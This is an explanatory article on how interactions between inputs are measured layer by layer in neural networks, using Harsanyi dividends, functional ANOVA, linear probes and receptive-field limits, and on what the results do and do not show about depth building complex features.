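# Do interactions between inputs grow stronger in deeper layers of neural networks?

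## What it means for inputs to interact at a layer

Two inputs to a neural network interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example "he is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, though neither word does alone. A network that handles this sentence properly must have a response to the pair that differs from the sum of its responses to the two words. Researchers have measured interactions in networks that classify images, judge the sentiment of sentences and predict text, and some have repeated the measurement at every layer. Some of these measurements rise with depth. Whether a rise is evidence that networks build complex features out of simple ones, stage by stage, depends a good deal on which quantity rose and how the experimenters measured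 it.

### Layers, and where interactions arise

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each is computed by a unit. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero.

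Most of the layer-by-layer experiments use convolutional networks or transformers. In a convolutional network, used mainly for images, each unit takes its inputs from a small window of the layer below. A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer adds an update to that vector. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and part from a small network that works on each position separately.

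If one quantity depends only on input a and another only on input b, any weighted sum of the two is still a sum of separate effects, so addition never creates an interaction. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) showed that interactions in ordinary feedforward networks therefore arise at units with nonlinear activation functions, and that a set of inputs can interact only if paths from all of them lead to a common unit. In transformers, attention also creates interactions, because it multiplies quantities that come from different tokens.

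### Masking and the Harsanyi dividend

Researchers measure what an input contributes by comparing the network's behaviour with and without it. A network needs a value for every input, so they replace the removed input with a neutral value, which is called masking. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng et al., 2024) uses the average value over the dataset for images and a special mask token for text.

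Write 1 for an input that is present and 0 for one that is masked, and let f be whatever number the experimenter reads from the network. The interaction between two inputs is then

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The interaction is the joint effect, f(1,1) − f(0,0), minus the two single effects, f(1,0) − f(0,0) and f(0,1) − f(0,0). A positive value means the joint effect is larger than the sum of the single effects. A negative value often means the inputs are redundant, as when either of two clues would be enough on its own.

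The last term is easy to forget, but it is rarely zero in practice. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, ran a sentiment model on "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". On a scale from −1 to 1, the sentence scored about 0.81, but the baseline was already about 0.54 because the model leans towards positive reviews. The word "but" lowered the score on its own, yet it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable", by a measure that also gives each pair a portion of the interactions among larger groups. A reader of English would expect roughly this, because "but" marks the turn from criticism to praise.

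For a larger group of inputs S, the interaction is what remains of the group's joint effect after one removes the single effects and all the interactions within smaller subgroups. Carrying out those subtractions gives an alternating sum over every subset T of S:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(T),

where |S| is the number of inputs in S and f(T) is the reading with only the inputs in T present. For three inputs it comes to f(1,1,1) − f(1,1,0) − f(1,0,1) − f(0,1,1) + f(1,0,0) + f(0,1,0) + f(0,0,1) − f(0,0,0). The number of inputs in the group is the order of the interaction.

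In game theory, I(S) is called the Harsanyi dividend. The inputs are players, and the dividend is the extra payoff a coalition produces beyond what its smaller coalitions account for. Some experiments use a related measure, the Shapley–Taylor index. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (2023) explains that, at its highest order, this index is a weighted average of the dividends of all groups containing the inputs in question.

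The dividends of all subsets, including the empty one, add up to exactly the network's reading on the full input. This holds for any function, including a network with random weights. Li and Zhang therefore raise the concern that the dividends might be a mathematical rewriting with no bearing on what a network has learned. To address it, they looked for properties that the algebra does not guarantee, such as sparsity. In networks trained on images, tables and 3D point clouds, about 20 to 80 groups per input had sizeable dividends, and the many other possible groups had dividends close to zero.

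### Functional ANOVA

Masking ties every result to the choice of a neutral value. Functional ANOVA (from "analysis of variance") replaces that choice with an average. For two inputs it writes the function as

f(a,b) = mean + effect of a + effect of b + interaction.

The mean is the average of f over all inputs. The effect of a is the average of f over b with a held at a given value, minus the mean. The interaction is what remains of f after subtracting the mean and the effects of a and b, so the terms add up exactly to f. With more inputs, each term is the average of f with a given set of inputs held fixed, minus the terms for all smaller subsets of that set. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this is the same alternating sum as the Harsanyi dividend. The only difference is that the Harsanyi dividend replaces a missing input with a fixed value, while this method averages over the input's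 values.

A large advantage of averaging is that, when the inputs vary independently, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of f. We can then calculate the fraction of the variance that comes from interactions, which we call the interaction share. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, apply this to image classifiers. They mask regions of a picture to random degrees and divide the variance of the resulting score into fractions for single regions, pairs, triples and so on, which sum to one.

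Inputs are often correlated in real data. Neighbouring patches of a photograph resemble each other, and some words tend to occur together. Averaging over only the realistic values of b for each a can give even a linear function a non-zero interaction term, which reflects the correlation in the data. Averaging over all values of b regardless of a requires the network to process combinations that were not in its training data. Experimenters can avoid both problems by constructing inputs that vary independently. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, put months of the year into three slots of a fixed sentence and vary them independently, which gives 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 combinations and allows an exact calculation.

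### One unit, two answers

A single unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are each 0 or 1, is a logical AND because it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With 0 as the neutral value, the masking formula gives an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when both inputs are 1. Each single effect is zero because neither input changes the output on its own.

For functional ANOVA, suppose that the four combinations are equally likely. The mean is 1/4. When a is 1 the output averages 1/2, so the effect of a is +1/4. When a is 0 the output is always 0, and the effect is −1/4. The same holds for b, and subtraction gives the rest:

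| a | b | Output | Mean | Effect of a | Effect of b | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 |

Each of the last three columns has a variance of 1/16, and the output has a variance of 3/16. The effect of a, the effect of b and the interaction therefore each account for one third of the output's variance.

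So masking attributes the whole output to the interaction, while functional ANOVA attributes a third of the variation to it. Both results are correct because the methods use different baselines. Masking compares everything with the state in which a and b are absent, and adding only one input to that state doesn't change the output. Functional ANOVA compares with the average state, in which b is present half the time, so switching on a raises the output on average. The single effects under masking also depend on the neutral value. If 1 were the neutral value and 0 counted as "present", each single effect would be −1, while the interaction would still be 1.

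A nonlinear unit does not always produce an interaction. Without the constant, the unit computes ReLU(a + b), and its four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because a + b is never negative for these inputs and the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

### Treating a group as one input

The number of subsets doubles with every added input, so nobody computes dividends for all the pixels of an image, and experimenters group inputs instead. The 3D shapes that Li and Zhang study usually contain 2,500 points, which would mean 2^2,500 subsets. Li and Zhang instead use 8 to 10 labelled parts per shape, such as the front wheel or the seat of a motorbike, and mask or keep each part as a whole. Ten parts require 1,024 runs of the network. Experimenters likewise group pixels into patches and words into phrases.

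Bundling inputs changes what counts as an interaction. A bundle's effect on its own is the sum of all the dividends inside it. If "green hand" is a single input, the interaction between its words becomes part of that input's effect. The interaction between two bundles is the sum of the dividends of every set made up of original inputs from both, so a pairwise interaction between two patches may contain interactions among dozens of pixels. The order of an interaction is the number of bundles involved, so the same computation can have different orders in two experiments that divide the picture differently.

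### Input-side and output-side interactions

The formulas need a single number f, but a layer has hundreds or thousands of activations. One option is to apply the formula to each activation separately and take the length of the resulting vector, as Arora and colleagues in effect do with the residual stream at the last token. Another is to use a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer while the network stays fixed. Cheng and colleagues train a probe at each layer to perform the network's own task, and use the log-odds it assigns to the correct answer as f. The choice of readout can change the shape of a curve, and so can a simple rescaling of the activations.

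Both of these experiments measure input-side interactions, which are how words or patches combine to affect the activations at layer l. Output-side interactions are how the remaining layers combine parts of the activation at layer l. To measure them, one splits that activation into parts, removes or alters the parts separately and together, and applies the same formula to the network's final output.

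The same network can easily show input-side interactions that rise with depth and output-side interactions that fall, because the two measurements cover different parts of the computation. An input-side measurement at layer l covers the computation from layer 1 to layer l, so it includes more nonlinear steps as l increases. An output-side measurement covers the computation from layer l to the end, so it includes fewer. A network typically computes its logits (the scores of the possible answers before they become probabilities) as weighted sums of the final activations. Weighted sums create no interactions, so output-side interactions in the logits must vanish at the last layer, apart from the effect of a normalisation step that many transformers apply just before the sums.

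### What "interactions grow with depth" can mean

In the simplest sense, interactions grow stronger when their raw strength rises, meaning their absolute size in the units of the activation or score. Raw strength depends on scale, so a layer that only multiplies every activation by ten also multiplies raw strength by ten. Arora and colleagues point out that residual-stream activations grow substantially with depth in the language models they study, mostly because the mean grows, and that comparing raw norms across layers would therefore be misleading.

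They report an interaction share at each layer instead, and the claim can also mean that this share rises. Multiplying everything by ten leaves the share unchanged, but the share can still rise without any new combining of inputs. For example, a first layer could have one unit that copies a, one that copies b and one that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), with binary inputs as before. The variances of the units are 1/4, 1/4 and 3/16, which total 11/16. The interaction accounts for 1/16, so the layer's interaction share is 1/11. If the second layer keeps only the ReLU unit, the share rises to 1/3, even though that layer has only discarded information.

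The claim can also mean that interactions in deeper layers have higher order, that is, they involve more inputs. Suppose the second layer takes the output u of the AND unit and a third binary input c, and computes ReLU(u + c − 1). This unit is active only when a, b and c are all 1. With 0 as the neutral value, its only non-zero dividend is that of the triple. This dividend is 1, as was the pair's dividend one layer earlier, so order rises from two to three while raw strength stays the same. Functional ANOVA splits the unit's variance into seven equal parts, one for each of the three single effects, the three pairs and the triple. Interactions therefore account for 4/7 of the variance, compared with 1/3 for the AND unit.

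The last meaning is that later layers themselves do more combining than earlier ones. Input-side curves do not measure this directly, because they also include interactions from earlier layers. In the residual stream, each layer adds its update to the existing vector, and functional ANOVA preserves addition, so the interaction term after layer l equals the term after layer l − 1 plus the term in the new update. An interaction that arises in layer 3 therefore remains at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. Even the interaction term of a single update can include combinations made by earlier layers, since a layer may copy or amplify what it received. Isolating what layer l does requires treating the parts of its incoming activation as the inputs and measuring how the layer combines them.

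### The hypothesis behind the measurements

Interest in these curves comes from an old idea about why depth helps. In a review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe an image network in which the first layer responds to edges, the second to arrangements of edges, the third to combinations that match parts of familiar objects, and later layers to objects as combinations of parts. In their Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) say they believe deep networks excel because each layer combines the previous layer's features, in many different ways, into more abstract ones.

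Some researchers have traced such constructions through the weights of a trained network. *Zoom In*, an essay on the wiring of vision models, describes a circle detector built from curve detectors, a dog-head detector built from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector built from detectors for wheels and windows. It also mentions circuits that implement AND, OR and XOR over visual features. OpenAI's announcement of Microscope, a collection of images showing what individual neurons respond to, included a similar example hypothesis that a car detector in one layer of the network InceptionV1 uses a wheel detector in an earlier layer.

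If networks work this way, the order of input-side interactions should rise with depth, and probably their share as well. But a complex feature can be built from simpler ones without any interaction between them. A car detector may simply add up the evidence from wheels and windows, in which case it behaves like ReLU(a + b) with inputs well above the bend. It behaves like the AND unit only if its threshold is high enough that it takes both wheels and windows to activate it.

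We also can't safely infer from a rise in the interaction share that a layer has built new interactions. LeCun and colleagues also write that higher layers amplify the aspects of the input that matter for telling classes apart and suppress irrelevant variation. A layer that suppresses the effects of single inputs raises the interaction share, as discarding the copies did above, even if it builds no interactions.

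### How far a convolutional layer can reach

In a convolutional network, some growth is certain before training begins. As Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) note in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a unit's value depends only on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. If pixel b lies outside this region, then f(1,1) = f(1,0) and f(0,1) = f(0,0), so the interaction between b and any other pixel is exactly zero.

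*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the size of the receptive field, the region of the input that a unit depends on. When every layer moves its window one pixel at a time (a stride of 1), the width of the receptive field is one plus the sum of (window width − 1) over the layers. With 3 × 3 windows, each layer adds 2 pixels, so a unit in layer l depends on a square 2l + 1 pixels across. Two pixels k apart fit into that square only if k is at most 2l, so they cannot interact before layer k/2. For example, pixels 20 apart cannot interact in layers 1 to 9, but may interact from layer 10 onwards.

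Away from the border, the number of other pixels a given pixel can interact with grows from 24 at layer 1 to 80 at layer 2 and 1,680 at layer 10. A linear probe does not raise this limit as long as its score is a plain weighted sum, because adding up units from all over the image creates no interactions. The limit also applies to an untrained network, since it does not depend on the values of the weights. A curve that starts at zero for distant patches and then rises therefore gives little information about learning unless the experimenters compare it with what the architecture alone would produce.

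Larger strides make the receptive field grow faster, because each one multiplies the contribution of all the layers above it. Araujo and colleagues calculate a final receptive field of 212 pixels for the classifier VGG-16 (2014), 483 for ResNet-50 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2 (2016). *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) gives widths of 49, 143 and 331 pixels for a medical image reconstruction network at depth settings of 1, 2 and 3. At a setting of 4, the field exceeds 640 pixels, the size at which all the pixels of the image can affect one another's reconstruction.

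These figures are upper limits, and real influence is much more concentrated. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field reach the unit by many more paths than pixels at the edge. Luo and colleagues show that in simplified networks, influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers. For 3 × 3 windows with equal weights, the standard deviation after 10 layers is about 2.6 pixels, although the field extends 10 pixels to each side. After 40 layers, the standard deviation is about 5.2 pixels and the field extends 40 pixels to each side. They also observed that the region of noticeable influence can grow during training. Their result is about the influence of single pixels, but a pixel that barely affects a unit will not usually interact strongly with other pixels at that unit. Noticeable interactions between distant pixels should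 therefore tend to appear well after layer k/2.

Attention has no such limit. In a transformer, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, each position compares a query vector with the key vectors of other positions, scales the matches so that they sum to 1, and uses them as weights in an average of the other positions' value vectors. The weights need not depend on distance. In language models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, but the last token can draw on everything before it, even in the first layer. Two words at opposite ends of a long prompt can interact there, if only because the weights must sum to 1, so more attention to one word leaves less for the other. Before the first layer, the vector at each position typically depends only on that position's token, so every interaction between tokens is zero. We should therefore expect some rise at layer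 1 in almost any transformer, but limited reach cannot explain a rise that continues through later layers.

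## Interactions read from every layer of image and sentence classifiers

Earlier studies had applied the masking formula to a network's final output. Cheng and colleagues applied it to every layer and describe their study as the first to extract interactions from intermediate layers. They used a seven-layer perceptron (MLP-7), in which each unit receives every activation of the layer below, and two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-20. They trained each network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). They also fine-tuned two transformers, DistilBERT and BERT-base, to classify sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) as positive or negative.

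### A common score for all layers

Two layers have different numbers of activations, with no fixed correspondence between them, so Cheng and colleagues compare layers using a linear probe on each one, trained on the network's training data. For each masked input, the score f is the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the probe gives the correct class. This score is 0 when p is 50% and about 2.2 when p is 90%, and it has the same units at every layer.

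For an MNIST image, the inputs are ten patches of 3 × 3 pixels on the digit. For a CIFAR-10 image, they are twelve patches of 4 × 4 pixels drawn at random from the central part. For SST-2, they are the words of ten-word sentences. Twelve inputs give 4,096 masked versions, and each version needs a score at every layer. The experiment used only 100 MNIST images, 30 CIFAR-10 images and 50 sentences. The twelve patches cover only 192 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, so the experiment can't show interactions that involve the rest of the image.

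### AND interactions and OR interactions

Cheng and colleagues call the Harsanyi dividend an AND interaction, because its effect appears only when every input in the group is present. AND interactions are awkward for describing redundant inputs. If a score is 1 when a or b or both are present, and 0 otherwise, the dividends are 1 for a, 1 for b and −1 for the pair, so one simple rule takes three terms. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a review that calls a film both "boring" and "disappointing", where either word is enough to produce the negative effect.

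An OR interaction expresses such a rule in one term. Its formula is the dividend with the sign reversed and the roles of present and masked inputs exchanged:

I_or(S) = − Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(N∖T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, N is the set of all inputs, and f(N∖T) is the score when only the inputs in T are masked. In the example, the formula gives 1 for the pair and 0 for a and b separately.

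A real score may contain both kinds of interaction, so the method splits the score for each masked version T into two parts. The AND interactions are computed from f(T)/2 + γ_T and the OR interactions from f(T)/2 − γ_T. Any choice of the numbers γ_T reproduces the scores exactly. Cheng and colleagues choose the values that minimise the sum of the interactions' absolute values, which favours a description with few sizeable terms. They also let the fit adjust each score by up to 4% of the gap between the full input and the fully masked input, because slight noise in the scores can change the interactions considerably. They keep only the interactions that exceed 5% of the largest one at that layer, and call these salient.

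At the networks' final output, this left about 21.8 salient interactions out of roughly 2,000 possible ones per MNIST image, and about 45.6 out of roughly 8,000 per CIFAR-10 image.

### Comparing each layer with the output

Log-odds tend to spread out as a probe becomes more confident, which would inflate every interaction at that probe's layer. To correct for this, Cheng and colleagues divide each interaction by its layer's average gap between the scores of the full input and the fully masked input. A value of 0.2 means the interaction equals a fifth of that average gap.

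This normalised strength is not an interaction share, because positive and negative terms can cancel in the gap while their absolute sizes add up. The dividends 1, 1 and −1 from the example above sum to a gap of 1, but their absolute sizes sum to 3. Dividing by the gap can also make interactions look large at an early layer whose probe barely distinguishes a full input from a masked one.

The next step is to compare each layer with the output, one group of inputs at a time. If an interaction is salient in both places and has the same sign, the smaller of the two absolute values counts as overlap. Any further strength counts as forgotten if it is at the layer and as new if it is at the output. For example, a pair with a strength of 0.3 at layer 4 and 0.2 at the output adds 0.2 to the overlap and 0.1 to the forgotten part, even though the pair is still salient at the output. If the two values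 had opposite signs, the overlap would be 0, the forgotten part 0.3 and the new part 0.2.

Adding these up for each order gives two ratios:

completeness = overlap / total strength at the output

redundancy = forgotten / total strength at the layer.

Completeness is the fraction of the output's interactions that a layer already has, and redundancy is the fraction of the layer's interactions that the output lacks. At the output, completeness is 1 and redundancy is 0 by definition, so some rise in completeness and some late fall in redundancy would appear even if the intermediate layers did nothing notable.

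### Order rises early, strength does not rise steadily

Probes on early layers had fewer high-order interactions than probes on later layers. Completeness started to rise in the early layers for most orders, and most of the final interactions were present by the middle of a typical network. High orders lagged and did not reach high completeness even in late layers. Redundancy usually rose first and then fell. Low-order interactions were generally stronger than high-order ones, both in the intermediate layers and at the output.

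The networks differed a good deal in how they got there:

| Network and data | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Gain final interactions | Gain final interactions | Mainly lose high-order interactions |
| MLP-7 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 | Have few usable interactions | Gain final interactions, with little redundancy | Change little |
| DistilBERT and BERT-base on SST-2 | Have few final interactions | Gain final interactions and many redundant ones | Lose redundant interactions, mostly of high order |

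MLP-7 also showed little redundancy on two tabular datasets, including one from a census. So redundancy commonly rises and then falls in these experiments, but not always.

The early part of the curves supports growth in order, since larger groups of patches or words become relevant to the probe's answer as depth increases, as one would expect if later layers combined what earlier layers had found. Steady growth in strength is not supported by the late part. In ResNet-20, the last layers lost high-order interactions without gaining others, so the normalised strength of those orders fell while the network was still computing its answer. The two transformers declined similarly after a peak in the middle.

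The interactions that late layers discard also matter for the idea that depth builds complex features. Cheng and colleagues found that different networks trained on the same task shared fewer high-order interactions than low-order ones, and that high-order interactions changed more when they added slight noise to the input. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) found a similar result at the output in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They trained two copies of the convolutional network VGG-16 on separate halves of an image dataset. More than 70% of the first-order effect in one copy also appeared in the other, compared with about 33% at the sixth order. Medium and high orders also grew stronger once the network began to overfit, or learn peculiarities of its training images. A high-order interaction can thus be an accident of one network's training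 rather than a complex feature built from useful parts.

But some of this instability comes from the formula. The dividend of a pair combines four scores, and the dividend of a group of six combines 64. If each score has an independent error of the same size, the error in the interaction is twice that size for the pair and eight times that size for the group of six. Cheng and colleagues checked that input noise is not a larger fraction of the signal in larger groups, but this check does not address how the formula accumulates errors.

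### What a probe leaves out and what it adds

A linear probe gives weight only to information that helps it predict the label. A sentiment network may well represent that "green hand" means a beginner, but if this has no bearing on whether reviews are positive, the probe gives it no weight and the measurement misses the interaction. The measurement also misses a useful combination of inputs if the layer computes it in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up. If a later layer converts the combination into a form the probe can use, the interaction first appears in the measurement at that layer, even though the network combined the inputs earlier.

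Deeper layers do tend to be easier to read in this way. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) showed experimentally that linear separability, meaning how well a linear classifier can tell the classes apart, rises monotonically with depth. The paper attributes this to the last layer, which has to separate the classes linearly. Rising completeness could therefore reflect gradual changes in how the layers encode interactions as much as the gradual addition of new ones.

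The word "forgotten" also implies more than the measurement shows. A probe on layer 4 can use only that layer's features, so it may rely on rough clues that the rest of the network never uses. Those clues then count as redundant interactions that later layers removed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the probe and the network may use different information, and say they chose a linear probe to measure how far a layer's features serve the task directly. That is a reasonable question, but the answer doesn't show what later layers do with those features. Finding out would require removing the supposedly redundant part of the activation and checking whether the output changes.

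With more than two classes, the score can create interactions that the layer does not contain. A probe computes a weighted sum z for each class, and the log-odds of the correct class are its z minus log Σ exp(z), where the sum covers all the other classes. That logarithm is not additive, so the log-odds can contain an interaction even when each z is a sum of separate effects. Suppose there are three classes, the correct one always has z = 0, input a raises the second class's z from 0 to 2, and input b raises the third's from 0 to 2. The log-odds are about −0.69 with neither input, −2.13 with only one and −2.69 with both, so the interaction is −2.69 + 2.13 + 2.13 − 0.69, or roughly 0.87.

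This affects the ten-class image experiments but not SST-2, because with two classes the log-odds reduce to the difference between two weighted sums. It also weakens the limit that receptive fields place on interactions in early convolutional layers, because two patches too far apart to interact at any unit can still interact in the probe's log-odds. Using the raw class scores z would avoid the problem.

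Another approach is to build a network in which every interaction has a known location. In *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023), each hidden unit is active only if every input in its receptive field is present, so its only non-zero dividend is that of the whole receptive field. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units in all layers. Researchers can therefore see which layer produced each interaction and which smaller interactions it was built from, without a probe. An interaction in this network cannot have a lower order than the interactions it is built from, but the design guarantees this, so it is not evidence about ordinary networks.

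### How much depends on the fit

The split into AND and OR interactions is not unique. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a function that adds three AND terms and one OR term. Rewriting the OR term turns the function into six AND interactions, and both descriptions match it on every input. Minimising the total size of the interactions is meant to select one description. But when they ran that fit twice on the same BERT model and sentence, with different starting values for γ, the two lists of the 100 largest interactions overlapped by only 21%.

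This is a serious problem for comparing layers. Completeness and redundancy depend on whether the same group of inputs is salient at two layers, and the method fits each layer separately. If two fits to identical scores can disagree this much, some of the "new" and "forgotten" interactions may come from the fitting. The effect may be smaller in the layer experiments because the 5% threshold keeps fewer and larger interactions than a list of 100 does. Using the same starting values at every layer would probably help too. Fitting one layer twice and reporting the completeness of one fit relative to the other would be a useful control.

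*Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) explains that slight noise in the output can strongly affect the extracted interactions, especially those of high order, and uses the same kind of noise correction. Each score can be corrected by up to 4% of the whole gap. In a calculation with AND interactions alone, the 64 corrections that enter a group of six could together shift its interaction by up to 2.56 times the gap. That is the extreme case, but the fit does use these corrections to make interactions smaller. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues found almost the same interactions with limits of 3%, 4% and 5%. This suggests that the exact limit matters little, but it doesn't show what happens with no correction.

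The sparsity seems to be more than a product of the fit. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the outputs of larger image classifiers and of language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and found averages of 10.2 to 79.1 salient interactions per input, depending on the model. The 100 largest interactions reproduced the scores of all the masked versions almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997 (1 is a perfect match). Ten inputs produce 1,024 such scores, so the interactions describe them much more briefly, though other short descriptions may also exist. Zhang and colleagues accept that AND and OR interactions are not the only way to represent what a network computes. They also regard these interactions as properties of the whole network, not of particular neurons.

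### A later test on protein networks

*Beyond Tokens* (Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and Yousefi, 2026) measures the interactions present in a layer separately from those a probe can read from it. It uses small networks that predict the fitness of a protein's variants from the amino acids at four positions. At each position, the paper compares the natural amino acid with one alternative, which gives 16 combinations. It splits each hidden activation into orders with a Walsh transform, which yields the same terms as functional ANOVA when inputs take two values in equal proportions. The interaction share is the fraction of the variance above first order, and computing it requires neither a probe nor a choice between AND and OR.

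First-order effects dominated throughout. The hidden layers moved some of the variance to higher orders, but the third and fourth orders remained comparatively small. Part of this shift comes from the architecture, because two of the designs first process each position separately, and only first-order effects can exist at that stage.

For the second measurement, a probe predicts the protein's experimentally measured interactions from the corresponding terms in a layer. In the plain multilayer perceptron, the probe's R² for third-order interactions in the last hidden layer was 0.106 higher with three hidden layers than with two, and 0.130 higher with four. The R² for fourth-order interactions also improved but stayed below zero, so the probe did worse than always guessing the average. None of the other designs improved significantly on either order. These results compare whole networks of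 different depth, and the deeper ones have more parameters, so Rahimimovassagh and colleagues do not attribute the gains to depth itself.

One design supplied pairwise interactions explicitly at the first stage. The probe's R² for pairs at that stage was about 0.25 higher than in the designs without them, but the probe read third- and fourth-order interactions in the last layer no better. This is weak evidence against the idea that networks given smaller interactions readily build larger ones from them. However, the training set had only 424 variants, none with more than two mutations, so training did little to push the networks to learn larger combinations.

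### A U-shaped curve that is not about layers

Another result from this line of research is easy to mistake for a depth curve. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, report that networks represent low-order and high-order interactions strongly and middle-order ones weakly. Here "order" does not mean the number of interacting inputs, which is always two. It means the number m of other inputs that are present while one measures the pair. For inputs i and j and a context S of other inputs, the interaction is

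Δ(i, j, S) = f(S + i + j) − f(S + i) − f(S + j) + f(S),

and the order-m interaction is the average of Δ over all contexts of size m. The score f comes from the network's output. The curve therefore runs from an almost empty picture to an almost complete one, and gives no information about which layer combined the two inputs.

The two meanings of order are related. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), the earlier conference version, connects the measure to the Harsanyi dividend. Δ(i, j, S) is the sum of the dividends of every group made up of i, j and any inputs from S. If i and j interact only as a pair, their interaction is the same for every m. If they interact only in a triple with k, it grows in proportion to m, because a larger fraction of the larger contexts include k. A strong interaction at large m may therefore come from the pair itself, from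 larger groups or from both.

Deng and colleagues found the U shape in convolutional networks, vision transformers, language transformers such as BERT, networks for 3D point clouds and perceptrons for tabular data. It appeared within about ten passes through the training data and remained until the end of training. They attribute the U shape to the number of contexts of each size. With 12 inputs, a pair has one context of size 0, 252 of size 5 and one of size 10. They argue that the many middle-sized contexts produce conflicting training signals, so the network learns those interactions poorly. Their derivation assumes that the signals average to zero. To match the observed curves, they also replace the number of inputs with a much smaller effective number.

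Averaging alone could also produce a dip, because Deng and colleagues average Δ over the contexts before taking the absolute value. If a pair's interaction is strongly positive in half of the 252 middle-sized contexts and strongly negative in the other half, the average is close to zero even though the pair interacts strongly in all of them. Taking the absolute value before averaging would show whether interactions in middle-sized contexts are weak or vary in sign.

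## Parts and wholes in image networks

Masking experiments test whether patches combine while leaving them in place. Researchers can also rearrange the parts and look for a response that the parts alone don't predict. Gestalt psychologists, who study how people group separate elements into wholes, have long used such tests. Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, applied one of them to the layers of 16 image networks.

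### The configural effect

The test starts with a base pair, two images that differ in one respect, such as the position of a dot. The experimenter then adds the same context to both images to make a composite pair. Because the added context is identical, it can help people tell the images apart only through its relation to what was already there. For example, an added dot might be close to the original dot in one image and far from it in the other. Psychologists call it a configural superiority effect if people find the composite pair easier to tell apart than the base pair, and a configural inferiority effect if they find it harder.

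In the test, people find the odd image out in a two-by-two grid. Biscione and Bowers cite an earlier experiment in which people answered 0.38 seconds faster when added dots created a difference in proximity. They were 0.36 seconds faster for linearity (whether three dots fall on a line) and 0.22 seconds faster for orientation (the angle of the line through two dots).

Most networks have no reaction times, so Biscione and Bowers presented each image separately and measured the Euclidean distance D between the two activation vectors at each layer. The configural effect is

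CE = (D_composite − D_base) / (D_composite + D_base).

It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the context moved the two images further apart. Like the interaction share, it does not depend on the overall scale of the activations.

This measure is closely related to interactions. Call the base images A and B, the composite images AC and BC, and the activations d. If the context adds the same vector to both images, their distance stays the same and the effect is zero. Any other value requires

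d(AC) − d(BC) − d(A) + d(B)

to be non-zero, and this is the interaction of the context with A minus its interaction with B. The reverse does not hold, because an interaction can turn the difference between two images in a new direction without changing its length.

The sign of the effect depends on how a unit combines the dots. Suppose A's dot and the context dot lie in the unit's window but B's dot doesn't. If the unit outputs 1 when the window contains at least one dot, it gives 1 for A and 0 for B, but 1 for both composite images, so the effect is −1. If it outputs 1 only when the window contains at least two dots, it gives 0 for both base images, but 1 for A's composite and 0 for B's, so the effect is +1. Although both units combine the dots, OR-like units therefore tend to produce inferiority effects and AND-like units superiority effects.

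### Negative in the middle, positive at the end

Eight of the 16 networks were convolutional networks trained on labelled photographs, including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNet-152. Four were vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The other four were trained without labels. The first experiment used 500 randomly generated sets of dot images.

At the output layer, most of the supervised convolutional networks showed superiority effects for proximity and linearity, and about half did for orientation. These effects ranked in the same order of size as in humans. The vision transformers responded consistently only to proximity, and three of the four networks trained without labels showed inferiority effects. Before the output layer, the networks were much more alike. The effect was negligible in early layers, clearly negative in middle layers, and positive,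 if at all, only near the end.

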